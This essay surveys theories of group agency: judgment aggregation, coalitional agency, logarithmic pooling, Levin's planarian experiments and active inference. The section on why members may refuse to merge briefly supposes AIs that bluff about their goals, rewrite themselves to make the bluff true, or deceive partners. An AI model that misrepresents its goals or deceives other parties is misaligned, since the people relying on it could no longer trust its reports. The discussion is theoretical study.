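In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use these results to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. A group that acts on its judgments needs them to be consistent, or it may commit itself to conflicting actions. If it settles each question only by the votes on that question, it can't guarantee consistency unless it leaves some questions open or puts one member in charge. List and Pettit therefore prefer to relax systematicity and give some propositions priority over others. They conclude that groups that do this, and so must sometimes overrule their members, are agents "with minds of their own".

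This conclusion requires nothing beyond the members and their procedure, because under a given procedure a group's views can change only if some member's views change. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. *Group Agency and Supervenience* argues that a rational group's judgment on one proposition must depend on its members' judgments across many propositions.

For example, in a second court, judges 1 and 2 might both deny that there was a contract, while judge 3 still accepts everything. In both courts, one judge favours liability and two oppose it. But if they vote on the premises, the original court holds the defendant liable and the second does not. Someone who knew only the judges' views on liability could not tell which court would hold the defendant liable.

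### Are group agents anything more than members and rules?

Someone who knew all the votes and the procedure could work out either court's decision in seconds. Critics therefore deny that the theorem gives us any reason to believe in a further agent. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the core inference in *Group Agency* is invalid. A group may have to believe what few of its members believe, and its beliefs may depend on members' views about other matters, but it does not follow that we cannot predict the group's beliefs from its members' beliefs. *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan 2017) also rejects the step from the theorem to irreducible group agents and traces it to an unstated premise. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that individuals choose the procedure, so the group has its autonomy because they set it up that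 way.

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues that there are no group agents, only individuals who coordinate their intentions. When votes produce an inconsistent result, she thinks we could say that the group failed to form a judgment. She accepts that talk of group agents is convenient and compares it with thermodynamics. The gas laws are much simpler than a description of every particle, but physicists can derive them from the statistics of particles. In her view, a description can be convenient in this way without adding anything new to what exists.

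List and Pettit reply that nobody can predict what a person will do by tracking neurons, so we are justified in explaining people by their beliefs and goals. They argue that it is also hard to predict a group from its members, so we are justified in explaining groups the same way. Spiegel objects that science has no theory of how minds arise from neurons, whereas anthropologists can already explain much of what groups do by what individuals do. She cites Michael Tomasello's account of how humans evolved to hunt together and later to share norms with strangers.

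List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends realism by arguing that we have provisional grounds for thinking that certain organised groups are agents. Social scientists cannot make sense of what these groups do without treating them as agents, and if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it has the property. We have the same kind of grounds for believing in gravity. List limits his claim to groups such as firms and states. Workers who go on strike act together, but in his view the strike alone does not make them a group agent.

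The critics are right that the theorem alone does not establish this. It rules out deriving the group's answer to a question from the votes on that question alone, but not from all the votes and the rules together. Spiegel's comparison with gases does not show that groups are unreal either, since physicists can explain temperature by the motion of particles and still hold that things have temperatures.

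Much then depends on whether social science needs group agents, and that varies with the group. Someone who knows how all three judges voted doesn't need to ascribe a mind to the court. But an observer of Samsung can't know what all its employees think about every connected question, so the firm's apparent goals may be the best available guide to what it will do. List goes further than the working test by treating successful prediction as evidence that the group really has beliefs and goals of its own.

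Dishonest voting creates a further difficulty for realists. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and judge 1 cares most about letting the defendant go free. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but votes that there was none. Judge 2 honestly votes the same way, so the majority finds that there was no contract, and the defendant wins. The court now officially holds something that judge 1 believes is false. An observer who treated the court as a single mind weighing its evidence would miss the reason, which is that judge 1 wanted the defendant to go free.

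List and Pettit address this problem in a chapter of *Group Agency* on making procedures *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each participant does best by following the rules honestly. The more a group's procedures fall short of this, the less plausible realism about its agency becomes, because its members' strategies explain its decisions better than group-level reasoning does.

### Group agents as artificial intelligence

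List argues that group agents and AI systems are alike in an important respect. He thinks the beliefs and goals that make something an agent do not have to be in a brain. He distinguishes biological, electronic and social "hardware" and suggests that a group agent is an artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures. Like many AI systems, it has to combine information from several sources, keep its conclusions consistent and revise them when new information arrives.

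In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company careless at every level, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List thinks we can close such gaps in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible, provided it can make moral judgments, has the information it needs and controls what it does. Similar gaps could open if an autonomous AI system does harm even though its makers and operators were careful. He proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet the same conditions or someone else takes on full liability.

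Holding the larger agent responsible also has drawbacks. A US regulator fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, and Spiegel points out that such a fine may hurt employees who knew nothing of the wrongdoing. For AI, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

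List also acknowledges that a company's employees are parts of the company, whereas an AI system's designers are only among its causes. He uses the impossibility theorem to answer the worry that a group is nothing beyond its members. That worry does not arise in the same way for a machine, because its judgments are not a function of its designers' judgments.

The difference shrinks when an AI system consists of several agents. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) observe in *Just aware enough* that researchers still have little guidance on when to assess such systems as individuals and when as collectives. The theorem applies either way, because its proof doesn't require the members to be human. If three AI models each judge the contract, the breach and the defendant's liability, their majority answers can contradict each other, as the court's did.

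## How agents with different goals can form a larger agent

The judges in a court disagree about the answers, but they are all trying to answer the same questions. People in a firm or a state also want different things, so combining them into a larger agent requires combining their goals as well as their judgments. The standard method in economics is to take a weighted sum of the members' goals. Some AI researchers think this method fails for agents that do not trust one another, and they want a theory that describes the larger agent and its members in the same terms.

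### What the theory has to do

Jan Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of how agents form larger agents. First, objects at every level must be of the same type, so that a superagent can be a member of a still larger agent. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Second, the theory must be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflict between layers and superagents that gain agency at the expense of their subagents. It must also be able to describe a corporation that holds different beliefs from its employees, or that has goals about them, such as making them more loyal. Third, the objects must represent intention in some way.

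Kulveit asked the language model Claude which theories qualify. Claude answered that game theory represents intention well but usually fails the first requirement, since players, coalitions and games are different kinds of object. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants, also fails it because its rules, unlike its participants, are not agents. These are quick verdicts, and game theorists do sometimes treat a whole coalition as one player, but they then assume the unity that Kulveit wants to explain.

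Kulveit named public choice, the economic study of collective decisions, as a clearly related field. Claude only asked whether public choice treats a collective as the same type of agent as an individual. Arrow's theorem gives a reason for doubt, because majority voting can turn individuals' coherent rankings into a cycle, which is not a ranking.

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, wants much the same thing and calls it a scale-free theory. He avoids "hierarchical" because a hierarchical theory could describe three layers that do three different things, and so not be scale-free. In 2025 he proposed *coalitional agency*, the view that every agent is a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and that those subagents are also coalitions.

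### Adding up the members' goals

Ngo starts from the standard model of a rational agent, the expected utility maximiser, which chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what a group of such agents must look like if the group is to be one too. Suppose that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that, apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

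U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

The proof, in outline, begins with the condition that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Its valuation of a gamble can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles in some proportion mixes each member's expected utilities in that proportion, and it must do the same to the group's. The group's expected utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, because no other function has this property.

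Ngo objects that this leaves the merged agent too few options. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value each extra cake as much as the last, whoever the weighted sum favours, even slightly, gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions. It may split the cake evenly, but even a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

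Alice and Bob might instead toss a coin for the cake. However, as in Kosoy's model, no utility function can rank a toss above both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo concludes that the merged agent cannot keep respecting Alice's and Bob's interests separately. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant uses similar reasoning but goes further. He rejects the independence axiom, the assumption of standard utility theory that rules out preferring the toss, because he thinks rational agents should be able to commit to fairness.

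The example depends on the assumption that each additional cake adds the same utility. Suppose instead that there are ten cakes and each person's utility is the square root of the number they receive. Giving each person five cakes yields a total of 2√5, or about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person yields √10, or about 3.2. The even split now has the higher weighted sum.

A critic of Ngo's argument pointed out that the merger can work even if every cake is worth the same. Suppose cakes are sometimes cheaper to make for Alice and sometimes for Bob, and neither knows in advance whose will be cheaper. A merged agent that weights them equally will always make cakes for the person whose cakes are cheaper at the time, so it will make more cakes in total, and each of them can expect more than from an even split. Ngo accepted the point but replied that such deals quickly fail if the bargaining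 is even slightly less than ideal.

Fixed weights also cause problems when agents have different beliefs. If Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 percent and Bob thinks it is 20 percent, they could agree that she gets all ten cakes if it rains and he gets them if it doesn't. Each would then expect eight cakes. An agent with fixed weights has no reason to favour this deal. Ngo supports his approach by citing work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which agents that merge despite such disagreements bet their influence on their predictions, so the better predictor's goals get more weight.

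### Why members may refuse to merge

Harsanyi's theorem takes the members' utilities as given, but in practice someone has to ask for them, and members can lie. If Alice reports twice the utility she gets from cake, she doubles her weight in the sum.

Another critic replied that two merging AIs should at least reach an outcome that cannot be improved for one without making it worse for the other. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, they can do this by becoming one expected utility maximiser, after a coin toss if necessary. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some decisions, their choices will sometimes clash. One spouse could avoid this by making every decision while giving full weight to the other's interests, but the other would have to trust that this would continue. Most people would rather keep some power and accept some inefficiency. Ngo thinks countries put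 up with the drawbacks of democratic competition for the same reason.

AI systems might have ways of building trust that people lack. In one proposal, two AIs watch together as a factory builds their successor, check that the successor runs the program they agreed on, and then give it their resources. Ngo replied that this helps only if the AIs' goals are written explicitly in their programs, and a neural network's goals are not. An AI that bluffs that it will be furious without more cake could also rewrite itself so that the claim becomes true, and then prove it.

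Others suggested that a very capable AI could infer its partner's original goals from the partner's training records, or that AIs could learn to reveal their inner workings verifiably. Ngo doubts the first suggestion because AIs of similar ability would also be better at deception. Whether AIs can merge more easily than people therefore depends partly on how well anyone can identify a neural network's goals.

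Simple goals make mergers easier. Ngo observes that a company comes close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, and that one company can buy another. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they reduced the complicated interests of each country to the simpler interests of its rulers. This gives agents with complicated values, including people, a worrying incentive to simplify those values to join a winning coalition, perhaps before they understand what they would lose. Ngo is fairly optimistic because most agents don't want their goals simplified and so have a reason to coordinate against such pressure.

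### Coalitions as procedures

Ngo argues that members who cannot trust one another's reports should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure. His best-known example is the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The cutter can guarantee herself half the cake, as she values it, by making the two pieces equally valuable to her. Neither person has to trust the other or reveal a utility function.

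The cut-and-choose rule is less robust if the cutter knows the chooser's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob cares only about chocolate. If Alice cuts, she can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob will take the first piece, and she will get nearly three-quarters of the cake. The rule is fully incentive-compatible only if there are limits on what the participants know.

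Ngo lists several other simple procedures. Each subagent could have sole responsibility for one type of decision, or the group could pick a subagent at random for each decision. Subagents could also vote between two options, or one of them could choose whom to put in charge. These arrangements give members some control over how the group handles problems nobody foresaw, so they don't have to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation, which no real firm or state could do.

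The members still have to agree on a procedure for making decisions. Ngo suggests using bargaining theory to choose one, for example the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option that maximises the product of the members' gains. Economists normally use such solutions to choose outcomes, and he knows of little work that uses them to choose decision procedures.

A more technical objection to Ngo's idea that coalitions are incentive-compatible procedures uses the revelation principle from economics. Suppose everyone in a company exaggerates their department's needs by half, and the company allocates money based on those reports. The company could instead collect honest reports, raise them all by half and allocate the money as before. Nobody would gain by lying under the new process, and the outcomes would be the same. Calling a coalition incentive-compatible may therefore tell us very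 little about what it does. Ngo's idea is more informative if it concerns the procedures that members actually use, since members must trust whoever adjusts their reports.

Another difficulty is that a procedure only turns the members' choices into a decision, and may have no beliefs or goals of its own. If it has none, it has the same defect as the contract in Kulveit's example.

### A market, an auction and a vote

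Ngo also works from the other direction to recover beliefs and goals. He starts with a single agent as described by active inference, which treats goals as predictions that are hard to revise, and asks how the agent's parts could handle conflict. A subagent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. Subagents get larger as the standard of consistency loosens, and might range from one concerned with a single object to one as large as an ideology.

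The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is an average that gives more weight to more confident predictors. This lets a subagent gain influence by overstating its confidence. If one subagent predicts 0 and another predicts 10 with equal confidence, the average is 5. If the second claims nine times the confidence of the first, the average becomes 9.

Ngo would use a **prediction market** instead. A share in "it will rain" pays one unit if it rains. A subagent that thinks rain has a 75 percent chance will buy shares at 0.60, since it expects to gain 0.15 on each. Traders will also correct logical errors. If shares in "rain" and "no rain" sell for 0.60 and 0.50, a trader can sell one of each for 1.10 and pay out exactly 1. Subagents can specialise in what they know, and the market's prices serve as the whole agent's beliefs.

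Actions need a different mechanism because someone who predicts a complicated plan can profit by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to succeed has to control all the parts. Ngo proposes an **auction** in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the resulting reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 8 should not bid 12, because winning would leave it 4 worse off. The auction thus removes the temptation to exaggerate a plan's value, which exists when the agent simply picks the highest-rated plan. Ngo calls this step a hunch. He also says he is confused about how active inference selects plans, and only suspects that its method rewards exaggeration. One reader objected that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later.

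Ngo expects voting to be the best mechanism for values, because no later event shows which values were correct, so bets in a prediction market could not be settled. He favours a method from the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model moral decisions as a parliament that selects each option with probability equal to that option's share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents each have 20 percent of the votes, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. If each votes for its favourite, their combined votes give each an expected value of 0.2. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The drawback is that subagents have an incentive to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

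The method resembles the random dictator rule that left countries in the pollution simulation without a stable goal. Ngo suggests judging each plan by how close its outcomes come to the vote's probabilities. This standard would not change with each draw.

His central conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that expected utility maximisers who bargained ideally over how to decide would in many cases arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote. The coalition's beliefs would then be the market's prices, and its goals would be the results of the vote.

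Consulting many subagents may also make an agent worse at acting. In *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom*, a comment thread on an earlier version of Ngo's idea, a critic cites the economist Robin Hanson on organisational rot, in which an organisation works steadily less well as its divisions lose their independence. The critic thinks coalitional agency would cause this by involving many subagents in each decision. Giving each subagent its own type of decision would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to settle conflicts between them.

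### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo's 2025 proposal contains few theorems. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops a related theory that meets Kulveit's first requirement. The theory models an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and the agent favours the outcomes it gives high probability. A group is another distribution over the same outcomes, so it is the same type of object as its members.

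There are two standard ways to combine distributions. Each uses weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. Linear pooling takes an ordinary weighted average:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

It has the same effect as choosing one member at random and letting that member decide. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms instead:

log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o) − log Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one member considers an outcome very unlikely, the logarithmic pool gives it a low probability unless other members strongly favour it.

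Lee and colleagues use log Pᵢ(o) as member i's utility for an outcome, so the logarithmic pool uses the same kind of weighted sum as Harsanyi's theorem. The group gives every outcome some probability, and more to those with higher totals, instead of always choosing the outcome with the highest total. This avoids the all-or-nothing choice that troubled Alice and Bob.

A member's *welfare gap* compares its expected utility in the group with its expected utility if its own distribution prevailed:

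Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The member benefits from joining if the gap is positive. The same quantity can be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the group's distribution departs from the member's and is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than its own.

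A small example, not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben are ordering dinner together. Both strongly favour pizza, but Ann prefers curry to sushi, and Ben prefers sushi to curry. The pools use equal weights and natural logarithms.

| Who decides | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | Ann's expected score | Ben's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | −0.375 | −0.458 |
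| Ben | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.458 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.417 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 | −0.360 |

Under the logarithmic pool, both do slightly better than they would alone. Each rates the other's second choice very low, so the pool moves some probability from curry and sushi to pizza. Under the linear pool, each gets the average of what they would get by deciding alone and by letting the other decide, which is worse for both than deciding alone.

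Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. This follows from the entropy formula. If no member loses, each member's entropy must be at least the pool's entropy plus that member's KL term. But the entropy of a linear pool is at least the weighted average of its members' entropies, so all the KL terms must be zero. Every member then already has the same distribution as the pool, and nobody gains.

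Logarithmic pooling has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are pizza and curry, and Ann gives pizza a 90 percent chance while Ben gives it 60 percent. The pool gives it about 79 percent, so Ben gains and Ann loses. In general, the pooled probability lies between the two members' probabilities. The member who gives pizza the lower probability can avoid a loss only if that member's own probability is at least half, and the other member can avoid one only if theirs is at most half. These conditions can't both hold, because the lower probability would then be at least as large as the higher one.

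Lee and colleagues prove that when there are three or more outcomes, groups of any size can exist in which every member gains. However, some agents are incompatible whatever their weights. Suppose there are three dishes. Ann gives pizza 80 percent, Ben gives curry 80 percent, and each gives 10 percent to each of the other two dishes. Since Ann rates her other two dishes equally, she gains only if the group gives pizza more than 80 percent. Ben likewise gains only if the group gives curry more than 80 percent. They can't both gain, because the group's percentages must add up to 100.

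The theory also works across several levels. If a member is itself a logarithmic pool, replacing it with its own subagents leaves the larger group's distribution unchanged, as long as the weights match. But a member may gain from joining while one of its subagents loses, just as a union might benefit from a pay deal that harms some of the workers it represents. This is one of the conflicts between layers that Kulveit wants a theory to describe.

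Finding subagents in this way is too easy to be evidence that they exist. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents, even if some are fixed beforehand. They acknowledge that these subagents need not correspond to identifiable parts of a real neural network. Someone who splits a language model into a helpful and a hostile persona would still have to show that the split improves predictions.

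### Is a high log score a benefit?

The results about who gains depend on using log-probability as a measure of welfare. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers train language models to give high log-probability to the training text. But training rewards a model for predicting text that others wrote, and it does not follow that the model benefits when text it considers likely appears, just as a person may expect an earthquake without wanting one.

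The impossibility in the two-outcome theorem depends on Lee and colleagues' choice to equate welfare with prediction, which their general definition does not require. Suppose dinner will be either pizza or curry. Ann wants pizza and Ben wants curry, but each gives their preferred dish only a 30 percent chance. An equal logarithmic pool gives each dish 50 percent, so both have a better chance of getting what they want than they expected.

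The comparison with acting alone is also questionable. In the first dinner example, Ann scores −0.375 alone because she chooses pizza only 90 percent of the time. If she always chose it, she would score log 0.9, or about −0.105, which is better than her score in either pool. The group improves her score mainly by making her favourite more likely, which she could do herself if she were free to order alone. The model also leaves out the consequences of refusing to join. For example, countries may accept a treaty that gives them less than full control because the alternative is war.

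Under logarithmic pooling, members can also gain by misreporting their distributions, which is the problem that motivated coalitional agency. In the incompatible pair, equal weights give pizza about a 42 percent chance. If Ann falsely reports 98 percent for pizza and 1 percent for each of the others, its chance rises to about 72 percent. Lee and colleagues analyze pools that use the members' true distributions, but they don't explain why members would reveal them. Ngo proposes markets and auctions to solve that problem, but nobody has yet shown that they produce groups in which every member gains.

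### Can one theory fit every scale?

Ngo expects a scale-free theory because he sees similar patterns in a person's inner conflicts, in companies and in civilisations. His earlier post *Coalitional agency* is based on the idea that dynamics in one type of agent often recur in others and at other scales. The post assumes that subagents have some awareness of their situation. Ngo considers this plausible for a subagent as broad as a worldview, but acknowledges that it becomes less plausible at lower levels.

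The definition also has a problem at the lowest level. If every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends, and Dennett's chess computer, which has no subagents, would not count as an agent. Ngo replied to a critic that the division stops at subagents with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He is willing to describe these as expected utility maximisers of very limited scope, which means the theory is scale-free only above that level.

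The same critic argued that strong coalitions tend to stop being coalitions. Once the parts work together closely enough, an observer can predict what the whole will do from its overall goal, without considering the parts. Ngo thinks this is true only of agents capable enough to plan for every consideration. Less capable agents, he argues, benefit from keeping parts that see the world differently. One part may be unable to find a specific flaw in another's clever plan, but still have good reason from experience to expect it to fail.

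Other critics gave reasons to think that some scales are special. Natural selection acts strongly on whole animals, and an animal's organs survive or die together, while the members of a human community can prosper at one another's expense. A community small enough for everyone to know each other can also manage without the bureaucracy a larger one needs. Developers usually train a language model as a single system, which may make that scale special for AI. A theory could allow for such differences by letting the strength of the members' shared interests vary, but it would then have to explain what determines it at each scale.

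Different questions may also call for different theories at the same scale. *A phylogeny of agents* gives the example of a fully automated firm run by many AI systems. An observer can model the firm as a market, a system that predicts its surroundings, or a single utility maximiser, and it may appear aligned with human interests under one model and misaligned under another. Someone investigating why two of the firm's systems keep outbidding each other would learn more from the market model, while a competitor trying to guess the firm's next price might need only the utility maximiser model.

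## Nested control in living things and the theories drawn from it

Living things are an obvious place to test a theory meant to hold at every scale. An animal consists of organs, organs of tissues, and tissues of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks the units at all these levels pursue goals. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) argues that every known mind is a collective, because every mind has parts, and that in living things the parts are agents too. A rat consists entirely of cells, but once it has learned its way to food, it has a memory and a goal that belong to none of them.

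A goal in this sense is a state that a system works towards and returns to after a disturbance, with or without awareness. A cell keeps its internal chemistry within limits. The tissue of a planarian, a small flatworm, rebuilds any missing part of the body in about two weeks and then stops.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin wants to compare agents as different as a cell and a person. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* points out that most measures of intelligence suit only one kind of animal, which makes them useless for lab-grown tissue or hybrids of animal and machine. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin instead measures an agent by its *cognitive light cone*, the region of space and time in which it can take measurements and try to change things. He draws distance along one axis and time along the other, and the agent's memory extends back from the present while its predictions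 extend forward. A tick has a very small cone, while *Bioelectric networks* notes that a human can pursue planetary-scale goals that may not be achieved until long after that person's death.

The cone measures only one aspect of an agent's size, how far its goals extend, and what belongs inside it is somewhat ambiguous. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* describes the cone as the limit on the goals an agent can represent and pursue. By that description, someone who wants humanity to last a million years has an enormous cone, but the cone is far smaller if it covers only what that person can measure and affect.

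Levin hypothesizes that cells get a larger cone by joining up. A single cell deals with its immediate surroundings, but a sheet of connected cells can work towards the shape of an organ that no one cell could sense as a whole. Much of the connection is through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. These channels in effect let cells compare their voltages.

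### Changing a worm's head without changing its genes

In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015), including Levin, tested what happens when regenerating cells lose this connection. They worked with *Girardia dorotocephala*, a planarian with a pointed head and two long flaps beside its eyes. They cut a fragment from just in front of each worm's tail, so that the fragment had to grow a whole new head. They kept more than 243 of these fragments for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, and then for seven days in plain water.

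Some of the heads were round, like those of the species *Schmidtea mediterranea*, and some were triangular, like those of *Dugesia japonica*. A few had thick necks and catlike flaps, like those of *Polycelis felina*. Others looked normal. The first two species are separated from *G. dorotocephala* by at least 100 million years of evolution, and *P. felina*, whose head shape appeared least often, is an even more distant relative. The brains inside the altered heads had also changed shape.

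Fragments that regrew in water alone, or in hexanol, a similar chemical that does not block gap junctions effectively, always produced the normal head. Octanol had no effect on uncut worms. It does not alter the worms' DNA sequence, and it became undetectable within hours of washing. The same genes can therefore produce several kinds of head, depending on how the cells communicate while they rebuild.

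To check the resemblances, the researchers marked corresponding points on the heads of more than 60 worms, removed differences in size and rotation, and calculated how far apart the average shapes were. Identical shapes would have a distance of zero.

| Head shape induced | Worms measured | Distance from the species it resembles | Distance from uncut *G. dorotocephala* | Distance from *G. dorotocephala* regrown in water |
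|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D. japonica* | 13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| *P. felina* | 5 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *S. mediterranea* | 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The *P. felina* heads are a striking match, though there were only five of them. The evidence for the other two species is weaker. The altered heads were no closer to the foreign species than to normal heads that had also been growing for ten days. That seems a fairer comparison than the one Emmons-Bell and colleagues stress, which is that the altered heads were closer to the foreign species than to uncut *G. dorotocephala*.

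Within about 30 days, with no further cut, the worms remodelled the altered heads into the normal shape. Someone who thought the tissue had the goal of building a *G. dorotocephala* head would have expected this correction. But the worm's cells may just have one stable arrangement once the drug is gone, and return to it as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Ascribing this goal to the tissue also doesn't help predict which wrong head a fragment will grow first. And since octanol stops small molecules as well as ions, the experiment cannot show that voltage alone carries the information.

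A related result is harder to explain as a temporary disturbance. *Dugesia japonica* can grow a head at both ends after three days in octanol (127 micromoles per litre in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*). According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, these worms regrow two heads when cut again in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues. The review calls this a permanent change in the shape that the tissue aims for. The stronger evidence for such a change is that the new pattern survives later cuts. A second head alone would not be enough, since *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* reports that one untreated culture produced four two-headed worms, and that researchers can also induce a second head by inhibiting a protein called β-catenin.

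### Predictions, errors and boundaries

Levin's experiments concern particular tissues. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, offers one mathematical description for agents of any size. Ngo borrowed its idea that goals are predictions that resist revision. An active inference agent has a *generative model*, which assigns probabilities to states of the world and to the observations they would cause. It acts and updates its beliefs so as to lower a quantity called variational free energy:

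F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

Here o is what the agent observes and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The agent's belief about that state is q(s), and E_q is an average weighted by that belief. The generative model is p(o, s), the joint probability of observation and state. It determines p(s | o), the belief that an ideal reasoner would hold after the observation, and p(o), the probability of the observation. KL, as in the pooling formulas, measures how far apart two distributions are, here the agent's belief and the ideal one. The last term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and is large when the observation is unlikely under the model.

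Suppose a small swimming animal's model gives an 80 percent chance that the water around it is warm. Its sensor reads "cool" 90 percent of the time in cold water and 10 percent of the time in warm water. A "cool" reading has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the surprise is about 1.35. If the animal keeps its 80 percent belief in warm water after a "cool" reading, KL adds about 0.52 and F is 1.86. If it updates to a 69 percent chance of cold water, KL falls to zero and F falls to 1.35, the lowest it can reach by changing its belief. But if the animal's preference for warm water is fixed, it can swim until the sensor reads "warm", which lowers the surprise to 0.30.

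This explains both perception and action, but making real choices also requires forecasting. The agent compares possible plans by their *expected* free energy, which favours plans likely to produce the observations it prefers or to teach it something.

In accounts of the brain, several such models work in layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below, and the lower layer sends back the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. Someone reading a story about a pet may predict the word "cat". If the page has "cut", an error at the middle letter travels upwards and the reader revises the word. Errors the system treats as reliable change its predictions more than errors it treats as noise. Movement works similarly. A higher layer predicts that the arm is raised, and the muscles remove the error by raising the arm.

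A firm can behave like this when head office sends each branch a sales forecast and the branches report shortfalls. Head office then either revises the forecast or gets the branches to sell more. But these levels differ from those of a superagent, which contains smaller agents. The brain region that predicts words does not contain the region that detects letters, so the theory also needs a boundary to describe one agent as containing another.

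That boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that statistically separates inside from outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. The blanket has sensory states, which affect the inside but are not affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside but are not affected by it. In a cell, the sensory states correspond roughly to receptors on the surface, and the active states to the molecules the cell releases.

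Blankets can nest. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which several agents form a larger one. One condition is that the agents affect each other only through their blankets. The outward-facing blanket states then become the group's blanket. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes simulations in which every cell has the same generative model, which stands for shared genes. Each cell infers its role from the signals it sends and receives, and together the cells settle into the shape of a body. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An active inference model of collective intelligence*, conclude that any such agent could in theory consist of smaller ones and belong to a larger one. This would meet Kulveit's requirement that objects at every level be of the same type.

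### Fitting one agent to a whole group

Researchers who simulate such groups choose the members' models, but they do not know what model the group has. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) recovered the group's model by treating the group like a person in a psychology experiment. They recorded what the group observed and did, then estimated which single active inference agent would behave that way.

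The group faced three slot machines. One gave the preferred outcome 80 percent of the time and the other two gave it 20 percent of the time. A sensory unit passed each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 active inference agents, each of which voted for a machine. An active unit then picked a machine at random, with each machine's chance equal to its share of the votes. Waade and colleagues focused on action precision, or α. An agent with a high α nearly always takes the option it considers best, and one with a low α chooses almost at random.

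When all the members had the same α, so did the group. When they differed, the group's α rose less than proportionally with the members' average. The researchers then changed the active unit so that it always took the most popular choice. This made the group far more decisive than its members, and larger groups were more decisive than smaller ones. Suppose each member picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the other two machines 20 percent of the time. A group that picks by lottery will also choose the best machine 60 percent of the time, but the most popular choice among 100 such members will almost always be the best machine.

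In the last experiment, the members wanted different outcomes, and the group's α fell sharply even though the group still chose by lottery. So from outside, a group of determined members who disagree looks like one agent who hardly cares about the outcome. The random dictator rule had the same effect on countries in the pollution simulation.

The group counts as an agent under the theory because it has a blanket and its behaviour fits a generative model. That is a modest achievement here, because Waade and colleagues put the blanket in place by hand and used fixed rules for the sensory and active units. The members also knew the odds already, so they had nothing to learn. Waade and colleagues did not compare their model with rival ones, and fitting any model to a group will produce some value of α.

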